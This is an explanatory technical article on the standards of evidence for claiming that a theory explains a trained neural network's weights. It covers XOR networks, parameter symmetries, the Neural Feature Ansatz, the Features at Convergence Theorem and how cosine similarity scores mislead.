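# Standards of evidence for claiming that a theory explains a trained network's weights

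## What it means for a theory to explain a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the function does well on a set of examples. Reading a list of the trained weights reveals almost nothing about how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the network's method from its weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working picture, in which training finds weights that implement an algorithm, and the algorithm turns an input into an output through a series of internal steps.

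Researchers in interpretability and in the mathematical theory of deep learning often propose a theoretical account of what a network has learned that is far shorter than its weights: a formula, an idealized model or a few lines of pseudocode. It is less settled what evidence should persuade anyone that such an account is right. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing, and they count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. Part of the difficulty is that "explains" can mean several things, which are easiest to tell apart in a network small enough to work through by hand.

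### A network with two hidden units

The XOR ("exclusive or") task has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or +1. The right answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks on this task, each with two hidden units. A hidden unit is a small calculation that sits between input and output. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds one more weight (a bias), and passes the result on if it is positive or passes on zero if it is not. The network then multiplies each unit's result by a readout weight, adds the two products together, and adds a final bias:

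output = a₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ · max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + b

That makes nine weights, counting the biases. Activations are the values that the hidden units take for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

A positive output means the answer 1, a negative output means 0, and an output further from zero means more confidence. The loss measures how badly the network is doing. Here it is the average, over the four inputs, of minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, so a perfectly confident and correct network would have a loss of zero. Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Theiss and colleagues ran ten million steps per network, and 296 of the 1,000 networks reached a loss below one trillionth.

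Those 296 networks fell into six types, three that use the difference between the inputs and three that use their sum. Theiss and colleagues wrote a formula for the weights of each type. The two most common types account for 171 of the networks. In one, the difference network, the hidden units compute max(0, (x₂ − x₁)/√2) and max(0, (x₁ − x₂)/√2), and the output is their total minus 0.71. In the other, the sum network, the hidden units compute max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2) and max(0, −(x₁ + x₂)/√2), and the output is 0.71 minus their total.

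| Input (x₁, x₂) | Right answer | Difference network: activations | Output | Sum network: activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.71 | 0, 1.41 | −0.71 |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | 0, 1.41 | +0.71 | 0, 0 | +0.71 |
| (−1, +1) | 1 | 1.41, 0 | +0.71 | 0, 0 | +0.71 |
| (+1, +1) | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.71 | 1.41, 0 | −0.71 |

The trained networks have the same pattern with much larger weights, because scaling up the weights of a correct network makes its predictions more confident and pushes the loss towards zero.

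### Four claims that come apart

Someone who says the difference formula explains a trained network may mean that it predicts the weights, the hidden activations, the effect of changing an activation while the network runs, or only the outputs. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

Different weights can compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden units of the difference network, each together with its readout weight, leaves the output the same because the order of terms does not affect a sum. But the two units are mirror images, so the swap changes the sign of every incoming weight. Someone comparing the swapped network with the formula number by number would conclude that the formula had all those signs wrong. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its readout weight by ten also leaves the function unchanged. Such changes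 are called parameter symmetries. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each unit can also be rescaled independently.

A fair comparison has to remove this freedom first. Theiss and colleagues folded each unit's scale into its readout weight, and paired up the units of two networks in the way that fitted best before measuring the distance between them. Each hidden unit has a boundary, the line in the space of inputs where it switches on. Of the 592 units in the 296 networks, 573 had a boundary at one of the distances from the origin that the formulas give, and 590 had a boundary at one of the angles they give. This is a good fit but not a successful prediction, because Theiss and colleagues derived the formulas after sorting the networks into types.

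Hidden activations are closer to the computation, but they can vary while the function stays fixed. For example, a third hidden unit added to the difference network with a readout weight of zero can be active on many inputs, but it contributes nothing to any output, whatever its incoming weights. Theiss and colleagues added such a unit to one XOR network, using incoming weights copied from a network of the opposite family, then duplicated the unit and scaled up both copies. The pattern of similarities among the network's hidden activations came to resemble that of the opposite family, although the network's output was unchanged for every input.

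*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves a version of this for two-layer linear networks, which leave out the max step. Such a network has hidden activations W₁x and output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activations to QW₁x but leaves the output the same. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose a network that still solved its task optimally but whose hidden activations, when plotted, trace the shape of an elephant. Activations can also stay fixed while the function changes. For example, flipping the signs of the difference network's readout weights and final bias makes its answer wrong on all four inputs without changing its hidden activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) accordingly warns against expecting similarity scores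 for activations to correlate with those for outputs.

Interventions can test a theory on states that the network never reaches on any input. For example, two accounts of the difference network might both describe its hidden units correctly but disagree about how it combines them. In one, the network adds the two activations and then subtracts 0.71. In the other, it takes the larger activation and then subtracts 0.71. At least one of the units is at zero for every input, so the sum always equals the larger activation, and the two accounts agree on every activation and output. But if we set both hidden activations to 1.41, the network outputs 2.12, as the first account predicts, while the second predicts 0.71.

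Some interventions are less informative. Setting the first unit to zero on the input (−1, +1) turns a right answer into a wrong one, which shows that the unit matters there, but both accounts predict this result. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that it is much weaker to claim that an intervention changes a behaviour than to claim that one has identified the mechanism behind it.

Outputs are the weakest constraint on an account of how a network works. The table already shows two methods with identical outputs on all four inputs, and a better-known pair comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found small networks that solve this task with the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that networks of similar structure often learn a different method, the Pizza algorithm. Both begin by placing the numbers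 a and b at angles around a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates together to get the angle of the sum. The Pizza, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes it, averages the two positions, which gives a point at half the angle of the sum, and then doubles the angle. For each frequency k that the network uses, the Clock scores a candidate answer c by cos(k(a + b − c)), while the Pizza's score has an extra factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. That factor does not depend on c, so both methods give the correct answer the top score. A test can therefore distinguish them by their raw scores, but not by the chosen answer alone.

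Knowing the weights exactly would settle the other three claims, because the weights and the input determine everything the network does. But most accounts match the weights only approximately, and a small error in the weights can cause a large error in the outputs.

### Explanatory faithfulness

Many researchers want an explanation of a network to get the intermediate steps right as well as the outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to a model, over a distribution of inputs, to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer on inputs from that distribution. An explanation that produces the same outputs as the model through a different algorithm has only "behavioural faithfulness".

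Another of the six XOR types shows the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Its hidden units compute max(0, u) and max(0, u + 1.41), where u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and its output is twice the first minus the second plus 0.71. This is exactly the difference network's function for all inputs between −1 and +1, including fractions. But on the input (+1, +1) its hidden activations are 0 and 1.41, while the difference network's are both 0, and no reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. The difference network's algorithm would therefore be an explanatorily unfaithful account of this network, even though it would be behaviourally faithful across the whole square of inputs.

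Ayonrinde and Jaburi set no threshold for how closely an explanation must match the network, and argue that there cannot be a single one. They cite a maxim called "Dmitry's Koan", which says that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is also a choice. Someone who wants to shift a model's behaviour slightly can use a less precise explanation than someone who wants a guarantee.

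The definition, read literally, also has a gap. The larger-of-two account matches the difference network's activations at every layer on every input, so it counts as perfectly faithful even though it is wrong about how the network combines its hidden units. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask that the explanation's causal structure match the model's at each stage. Checking this requires interventions or a direct reading of the weights.

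A theory can also explain a network at different levels of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that runs the algorithm. They place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm, but an algorithm can itself be described in more or less detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are rival explanations or two versions of one therefore depends on how much detail the theory specifies.

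Sharkey and colleagues instead define understanding practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Mistaking the shifted network above for the difference network causes no errors in predicted outputs inside the square, but it does outside. On the input (+3, −3), the difference network outputs 3.54 and the shifted one 0.71.

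### How the weights arose, and what they compute

Explaining how training produced a network's weights differs from explaining what those weights do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon et al., 2026) argues for a theory of the first kind, a "learning mechanics" that would predict features of the training process, the hidden activations, the final weights and the network's performance. In the paper's analogy, learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning, while mechanistic interpretability aims to be its biology.

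A theory can account for the weights that training produces without explaining how they solve the task, or the reverse. Rerunning the training code from the same starting values would reproduce all nine weights of an XOR network without showing how the network solves XOR. Conversely, the difference formula shows how the network solves XOR but not why 83 training runs ended there while 88 ended at the sum network. Theiss and colleagues used all four examples at every step of training, so the random starting weights must have determined which network each run reached.

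An account of training can, however, determine what the function leaves open. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) showed that two linear networks trained on the same data from small random weights develop identical patterns of similarity among their hidden activations, because this kind of training finds the smallest weights that perform the task. Theiss and colleagues proved a related result for networks with the max step. Among all the rearrangements of a network that their symmetries allow, those with the smallest total squared weights share a single similarity pattern, under conditions that all six XOR types meet. Selecting for the smallest weights would rule out an idle unit with large incoming weights. The argument applies to a given network only if its training favoured small weights, which someone has to check.

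### Two questions to ask of any test

A perfect test result means little if many incompatible accounts of the network would also get one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for such accounts in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of the network's parts that might carry out the task, and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, the units in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that respond to interventions as each algorithm requires. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

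Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply works as long as the competing explanations agree on every question that people will use them to answer.

Whether a theory's predictions match a network's outputs depends on which inputs the test covers. Barez and colleagues point out that when two models have identical input–output behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts that fail when conditions change. The XOR networks allow an exact calculation. If the sum formula is used to explain the difference network, it gives the right output on all four training inputs. On inputs drawn uniformly from the square between those four points, it agrees with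 the network exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

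## Comparing predicted weights with learned weights

The most direct test of a theory that predicts a network's weights is to train the network and compare the learned weights with the predicted ones. The match is almost never exact, so researchers summarize it in a single score, and their choice of score determines which errors affect the result.

### Scores for comparing two matrices

The weights between two layers form a matrix. Let P be a predicted matrix and W a learned matrix of the same shape. Their inner product ⟨P, W⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the length ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries.

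- Cosine similarity is ⟨P, W⟩ / (‖P‖ ‖W‖).
- Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting from each matrix the average of its own entries.
- Relative error is ‖P − W‖ / ‖W‖.

Doubling every entry of a perfect prediction leaves its cosine similarity and Pearson correlation at 1 but raises its relative error from 0 to 1. Adding the same constant to every entry leaves the Pearson correlation at 1 but changes the other two scores.

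If P has a cosine of c with W, the best rescaling of P accounts for a share c² of the squared length of W and has a relative error of √(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.9, the share is 81% and the error is 0.44. At 0.7, the share is 49% and the error is 0.71, so more than half of the squared length of W lies outside the predicted direction.

None of these scores removes the parameter symmetries. For instance, swapping the XOR difference network's two hidden units leaves its function unchanged, but the cosine similarity between its old and new incoming weights is −1. A theory of weights needs some way to handle these symmetries.

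### Deriving a transformer's weights from word statistics

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights of a small transformer early in training, using only statistics of the training text. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads a passage as a series of tokens and predicts the next token at each position. In this study, the tokens are whole words from a vocabulary of 3,000.

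The version they analyzed represents each word as a list of 3,000 numbers, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. Each layer has an attention matrix, which scores how much one word should draw on each earlier word, and a value matrix, which transforms the information drawn. Other weights score the distance between positions. An output matrix converts the result into a score for each possible next word. The rows and columns of all three kinds of matrix correspond to words, so there are no interchangeable hidden units and each entry can be compared directly with a formula. Ordinary language models compress words into much shorter lists of numbers, so their weights can't be compared with a formula as directly.

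The formulas combine three tables of word statistics:

- The bigram mapping, B, records which words follow which. Its entry for words i and j is P(i)·P(j | i) − P(i)/3000, where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(j | i) is the chance that j comes next. The subtracted term is what the entry would be if every word were equally likely to follow. In the children's stories that Im and colleagues used, "red" has high entries for "ball" and "truck".
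- The interchangeability mapping, BᵀB, is high for pairs of common words that tend to follow the same words. It links "happy" to "sad" and "excited".
- The context mapping, Φ, records how likely word j is to appear anywhere earlier in a passage that has reached word i, again minus an average. It links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

These tables appear in the weights because of how training starts. The initial weights are close to zero, so the network gives every word a probability of 1/3000. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each training step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, from the weights. For the output matrix, the negative of the first gradient is B, the gap between the observed next-word frequencies and a uniform guess, so after s steps the output matrix is about sηB.

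The gradient for a value matrix contains the output matrix as a factor, so the value matrix barely changes until the output matrix has grown. Over s steps, its updates add up to about ½s(s − 1)η² times ΦᵀBᵀ. The gradient for an attention matrix contains both the output matrix and the value matrix, so the attention matrix's first appreciable term is of order s⁴η⁴. That term is proportional to a matrix Q, built from BᵀB, Φ and the training passages, which measures how well one word predicts what will follow another. Im and colleagues call these first terms the gradient leading terms, and they are the same for every layer.

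The theorem bounds the difference between the leading terms and the true weights, but only for a limited number of steps:

s ≤ (1/η) · min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

Here T is the length of a passage and L is the number of layers. Im and colleagues tested a three-layer network on passages of 200 words, for which the smaller term is 1/36. The theorem therefore covers five steps at a learning rate of 0.005 and none at 0.05. Within the allowed range, the permitted error in the output matrix grows with the square of sη, while the prediction grows in proportion to sη, so the error allowed relative to the prediction increases with each step.

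### How far training had gone when the weights matched

The experiments ran far beyond that limit. Im and colleagues trained on 65,536 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, in batches of 2,048. This gives 32 steps per epoch (one pass through the data) and 3,200 steps in 100 epochs. They used two learning rates, and the lower one produced the best scores.

| Vocabulary | Learning rate | When measured | Cosine similarity | Loss |
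|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.005 | Lowest over 100 epochs | Attention 0.9995, value 0.9992, output 0.9985 | Not given |
| 10,000 word pieces | 0.005 | Lowest over 10 epochs | Attention 0.9999, value 0.9988, output 0.9979 | Not given |
| 3,000 words | 0.05 | After 30 epochs | At least 0.9 for every matrix | Not given |
| 3,000 words | 0.05 | After 100 epochs | Above 0.7 for every matrix | 5.35, down from 8.00 |

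The starting loss of 8.00 matches a uniform guess among 3,000 words, since the natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8.0. A loss of 5.35 corresponds to choosing among roughly 210 equally likely words. The network had learned something by then, but it was still a poor model of simple stories.

The network had learned much less when the match was near 1. As long as the steps are small, 3,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.005 move the weights about as far as 320 steps at 0.05, which is ten epochs of the faster run. So the scores above 0.998 describe a network near the beginning of its training, and without a reported loss we can't tell how much it had improved on a uniform guess. These scores are still a success, because the theorem covers only five steps and the formulas gave almost exactly the right direction for 3,200. But the fit got worse as the network improved, and the lowest score that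 goes with a known improvement in the loss could leave half of the sum of the squared weights unexplained.

Cosine similarity also tests only the direction of each matrix, though the formulas predict its size too. The sizes should grow at very different rates, and measuring the relative error between the predicted and learned matrices would have tested this.

In an appendix, Im and colleagues tested whether the predicted part of the weights matters to the network. Using the trained network from the faster run, they removed the component along the leading term from one matrix at a time and measured the loss again. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.349 to 8.287, which is worse than guessing uniformly. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.192 and 6.526. The loss barely changed for the attention matrices, reaching at most 5.361, an increase of less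 than half a percent of the total reduction in loss from training.

Im and colleagues point out that their theory predicts this order, because the output matrix receives the largest updates and the attention matrices the smallest. The result is good evidence for the theory's account of the output and value matrices, but it is awkward for the account of the attention matrices. The formula matches their direction with a cosine above 0.7, yet the network does almost as well without the matching part, so the theory of the attention weights explains little of what this network could do at a loss of 5.35. The test also only removed the predicted component, which shows whether the network needs it. Keeping only that component would show whether it is enough.

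### The comparison with Pythia

Im and colleagues then studied Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They did not compare its learned weights with predicted weights. Pythia compresses its representations of words, splits attention among several heads per layer, and has extra layers of hidden units, so its matrices have different shapes from those in the theory.

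For attention, they averaged the attention weights over the heads in a layer and used Pythia's activations for each word to convert the average into a word-by-word table. They then computed the table's covariance matrix, which records how similar the table's entries are for each pair of words, and compared it with the covariance matrix of Q. For the value matrices, they compared the covariance of Pythia's activations after each layer with the covariance of ΦᵀBᵀ, so this comparison uses the learned weights only indirectly, through the activations.

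Covariance matrices discard information. Flipping the sign of every entry in a table leaves its covariance unchanged, so a model that attended most to the words that Q ranks lowest would get the same score as one that followed Q exactly. The comparison can support the claim that Pythia groups words as the theory predicts, but it cannot show that the formulas give Pythia's weights.

Early in training, the match was strong in every layer for the activations and in every layer but the first for attention. It then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. Im and colleagues plotted checkpoints only up to step 512. They interpret the change as a shift from fixed word associations towards richer knowledge. That is plausible, and it means the theory describes the part of training before Pythia became useful.

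### A case where theory reaches the end of training

Some theories predict weights all the way to convergence, but in a much simpler setting. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, Wu and Cao (2026) studied a transformer that labels a new point by a majority vote among the K labelled points closest to it. The network finds one neighbour at a time and records each result before looking for the next.

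They proved that, at every step of training, the whole attention matrix has the form diag(αI, 0, βI). Here α multiplies the part that compares the points' coordinates, β multiplies the part that compares their position labels, and every other entry is zero. As training continues, α grows without limit, β falls without limit, their ratio β/α approaches −2, and the loss approaches zero.

The weights also show how the network solves the task. The points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so the similarity between any point and the query is between −1 and 1. Divided by α, an unused point's score is its similarity to the query, while the score of a point the network has already chosen is its similarity minus 2. The closest unused point therefore always has the highest score.

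The proof depends on symmetry. The points are spread uniformly over the sphere, so rotating all of them leaves the problem unchanged, and the gradient has no preferred direction. Wu and Cao also start the attention matrix at zero, hold the value matrix fixed and train on the exact average loss rather than an estimate from a finite sample. Text has no such symmetry, which is partly why Im and colleagues could follow their network only through leading terms.

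### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Another approach is to look for a relation that trained weights satisfy, without trying to predict the weights from data. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known candidate, the Neural Feature Ansatz, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.

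It relates two square matrices for each layer. The first is WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input, and each off-diagonal entry measures how similarly two inputs feed the hidden units. Reordering the hidden units, which is one of the parameter symmetries, leaves WᵀW unchanged.

The other matrix is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. For each training example, take the gradient g of the network's output with respect to the layer's inputs, form the matrix ggᵀ, and average over the examples. Each diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to one input. The ansatz is the claim that

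WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ

for some power s. In words, training puts large weights on the inputs that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues stated it with s = 1.

The XOR difference network satisfies the ansatz exactly. Its output depends only on x₂ − x₁, so any nonzero gradient points along (−1, 1), and both WᵀW and the AGOP are multiples of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The shifted network computes the same function between −1 and 1 with different hidden activations and also satisfies the ansatz exactly, so a perfect score does not distinguish the two networks.

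Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to recognize features in photographs of celebrities' faces. For the first layer, the Pearson correlation between the two matrices was 0.998 for smiling, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow, 0.991 for rosy cheeks and 0.970 for neckties. The ansatz's reputation rests on these figures, but broader tests gave lower ones. Across 121 classification tasks on tabular data, using networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation was above 0.85. In those tests they subtracted each layer's initial random weights before computing WᵀW, so the result concerns the change in the weights during training rather than the final weights.

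A network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy depended mainly on the eye region, which the AGOP highlighted. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22%. This is a useful discovery about the network, but it gives little support to the ansatz. The AGOP measures sensitivity by definition, so it should pick out pixels that affect the network's output whether or not the weights are proportional to it.

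### Why the two matrices resemble each other

The learned weights W appear on both sides of the ansatz, which compares WᵀW with the average gradient outer product (AGOP) with respect to the layer's inputs. *Feature learning as alignment* (Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala, 2024) rewrites the AGOP as WᵀKW, where K is the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's outputs. If K were the identity matrix, the two sides would match perfectly for any W.

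To see how much of the score came from training, they replaced K in a network with a cosine similarity of 0.93 with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The score fell to 0.53, so more than half of it did not depend on any learned relation between K and W. The rest reflects a real alignment, which they attribute to gradient descent. The updates to W depend on gradients at the layer's outputs, and K summarizes those same gradients, so the changes in W line up with K. They proved this for the early part of training in a simplified setting.

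*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proved that the right power s also depends on depth, and is 1/L for a linear network with L layers. With two layers, the AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers start out balanced (W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ), training by very small steps keeps them balanced, so the AGOP equals (W₁ᵀW₁)². Each extra layer adds one to this exponent, so W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L). If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay, a term in the loss that penalizes large weights, balances them over time.

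This is a precise result about linear networks. There is no comparable rule for nonlinear networks, and trying several powers and keeping the one that fits best is fitting the ansatz to the network rather than testing it.

Tansley and colleagues also give a nonlinear network, small enough to check by hand, for which no power works. The function to learn is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), on inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden units represents it perfectly, with one unit for each term. Then WᵀW is the identity matrix. The gradient is (1, 1) when both inputs are positive, (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one is, and (0, 0) when neither is. Averaging the four cases gives

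AGOP = ¼ × the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz is false here. But the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89. Taking the square root of the AGOP first raises it to 0.97, and smaller powers bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1, because after subtracting each matrix's average entry, the two differ at most in scale. A two-by-two matrix is an extreme case, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues used Pearson correlation as their score.

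The match can also change while the function stays the same. If we add a third hidden unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and a readout weight of zero, WᵀW becomes the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1.

Researchers still state the ansatz in general terms despite such counterexamples. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), which builds on the ansatz, describes it as empirically validated and applies it to any layer of a fully trained network.

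### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a relation that they could prove. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss for some positive number λ. For training example i, let hᵢ be the input to the layer and gᵢ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. With n examples, the theorem is

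WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) · Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

at any critical point, meaning any setting of the weights at which the slope of the loss with respect to W is zero. There is no power to choose and no unknown constant of proportionality.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let rᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the layer's output, Whᵢ. The slope of the total loss with respect to W is λW + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢhᵢᵀ, and at a critical point it equals zero.
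2. Multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule Wᵀrᵢ = gᵢ, so λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.
3. Move the sum to the other side and divide by λ.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the theorem on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. At the end of training, the theorem's right-hand side generally had a higher correlation with WᵀW than the AGOP did, but it did badly earlier. In the photograph networks, its correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply to nearly 1 as the networks finished fitting their data. The AGOP's correlation did not fall this low earlier in training, so the AGOP may be the better guide to a network that has not converged.

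The two formulas work about equally well in a learning algorithm. Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the ansatz into the Recursive Feature Machine, which repeatedly fits a simple predictor and uses its AGOP to reweight the inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the ansatz in this algorithm with their own formula. Over 120 datasets, average accuracy was 85.22% with their formula, 85.10% with the ansatz, and 83.71% with no reweighting. They also showed that, for a common class of predictors, the two updates differ only in how they measure the similarity between pairs of data points, and that the two measures were almost proportional on a modular addition task. This helps explain why the ansatz often holds.

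### A network where the ansatz fails

To pull the two formulas apart, Boix-Adsera and colleagues designed a task with four inputs and the target

f(x) = 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Almost every training example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With a probability of one in 100,000, each input instead takes the value 0, 1 or 2 at random. The network has one hidden layer of ten units, each of which squares its total input.

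Suppose the network learns the target exactly. The target's gradient is (0.02x₂, 0.02x₁, x₄, x₃), which at the common point is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The AGOP therefore has entries of 0.0004 for the first two inputs. The last two inputs affect the output only on the rare examples, which add about 0.000017 to those inputs' diagonal entries. By this measure, the first two inputs matter most.

The weights follow the opposite pattern. Weight decay favours the smallest weights that compute the function, and the large term x₃x₄ needs much larger weights than the small term 0.02·x₁x₂, however rarely it affects the output. A formula that Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove for the smallest such weights gives a diagonal of about (0.05, 0.05, 0.63, 0.63) for WᵀW. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP is about 0.08.

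When they trained the network for a million steps, the AGOP scored below 0.068 and the theorem's formula scored 0.994. Taking the square root of the AGOP would raise the idealized figure from 0.08 to about 0.24. But they proved that, for any fixed power of the AGOP, some choice of the task's settings makes the similarity as close to zero as desired.

They built the task to make the ansatz fail, so it doesn't show how often the ansatz fails in practice. But the cause of the failure is more general. The AGOP is an average over the data, so it may barely reflect a computation that the network performs only on rare inputs, even if that computation takes up most of the network's weights. Anyone worried about rare but dangerous behaviour would want an explanation to cover such a computation.

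### What a perfect match with the theorem means

The theorem's score of 0.994 does not show that it explains this network better than the ansatz does. The theorem holds at every critical point, including poor solutions where training gets stuck. Its right-hand side is also computed from the trained network's own activations and gradients, whereas the bigram mapping makes its prediction from the data.

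A network with a single weight w shows how little we can learn from the match. Suppose its output is wx, and we train it on one example, x = 1 with target y = 1, using the loss ½(w − y)² and weight decay λ = 0.1. Training converges to w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, where both sides of the theorem equal 0.83. If we stop training at w = 0.5, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 2.5, so the mismatch correctly shows that training has not finished.

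If the right answer is instead −1, training converges to w ≈ −0.91, and both sides again equal 0.83. The two networks give opposite answers to every nonzero input, but the theorem matches both exactly, with the same numbers.

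## How similarity scores mislead

The one-weight network shows that we can have a perfect match and still not know what a network computes. Most reported matches are imperfect, so we also need to know whether the unmatched part affects the output.

### What a cosine leaves out

The best rescaling of a predicted matrix P accounts for a share c² of the squared length of the learned matrix W, where c is their cosine. To derive this, multiply P by a number k. The squared length of the error is then

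‖W − kP‖² = ‖W‖² − 2k⟨P, W⟩ + k²‖P‖²

This is smallest when k = ⟨P, W⟩/‖P‖², which leaves ‖W‖² − ⟨P, W⟩²/‖P‖². Since ⟨P, W⟩ = c‖P‖‖W‖, the smallest possible error is

(1 − c²) · ‖W‖²

If a theory's predicted weights have a cosine similarity of c with the trained weights W, even the best rescaling of the prediction leaves a fraction 1 − c² of W's squared length unexplained. That fraction is 19% at a cosine of 0.9 and 51% at 0.7. Explaining 99% of the squared length requires a cosine of about 0.995.

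A predicted weight matrix can have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the learned matrix and still give the wrong output. Suppose the learned matrix is W = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 1, and the prediction is P = diag(10, 0). Their inner product is 100 and their lengths are √101 and 10, so the cosine is 0.995. If the next layer outputs only the second coordinate, the network's output is x₂, but the predicted output is zero for every input, even if P is rescaled.

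The rival prediction diag(0, 1) has a cosine of only 0.10 with W but gets every output right, so using cosine similarity to choose between the two accounts would favor the useless one.

Cosine similarity can mislead because it weights each error by the size of the weights involved, while the error's effect on the output depends on how much the inputs vary in that direction and how strongly the result affects later layers. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, and it includes a term for input directions that never occur in the training data. The incoming weights in those directions can take any values, so they could make up most of the squared length of the weight matrix without affecting the output on any training example.

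One remedy is to weight the comparison by the data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) multiplies each matrix by the main directions of variation in the activations, scaled by how much the activations vary along each, before computing cosine similarity. This accounts for variation in the inputs but not for the readout, so if both inputs in the diagonal example vary equally, the data-weighted cosine is still 0.995.

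### A shared mean or one dominant direction

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If we subtract their average, (10, 0), from each, the cosine becomes −1. The high score came entirely from the first coordinate, which is 10 in both vectors.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found two layers in XLNet, an early transformer language model, where a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In the final layer, the top dimension had an average activation of 180, while the other dimensions averaged about −0.08. Cosine similarity between activations in those two layers therefore measures almost nothing about the other dimensions.

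A shared mean can also hide agreement. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares several models' unembedding weights, which turn a final activation into a score for each word. One model's raw similarities between words were anti-correlated with those of every other model. Subtracting the average over the vocabulary raised agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885.

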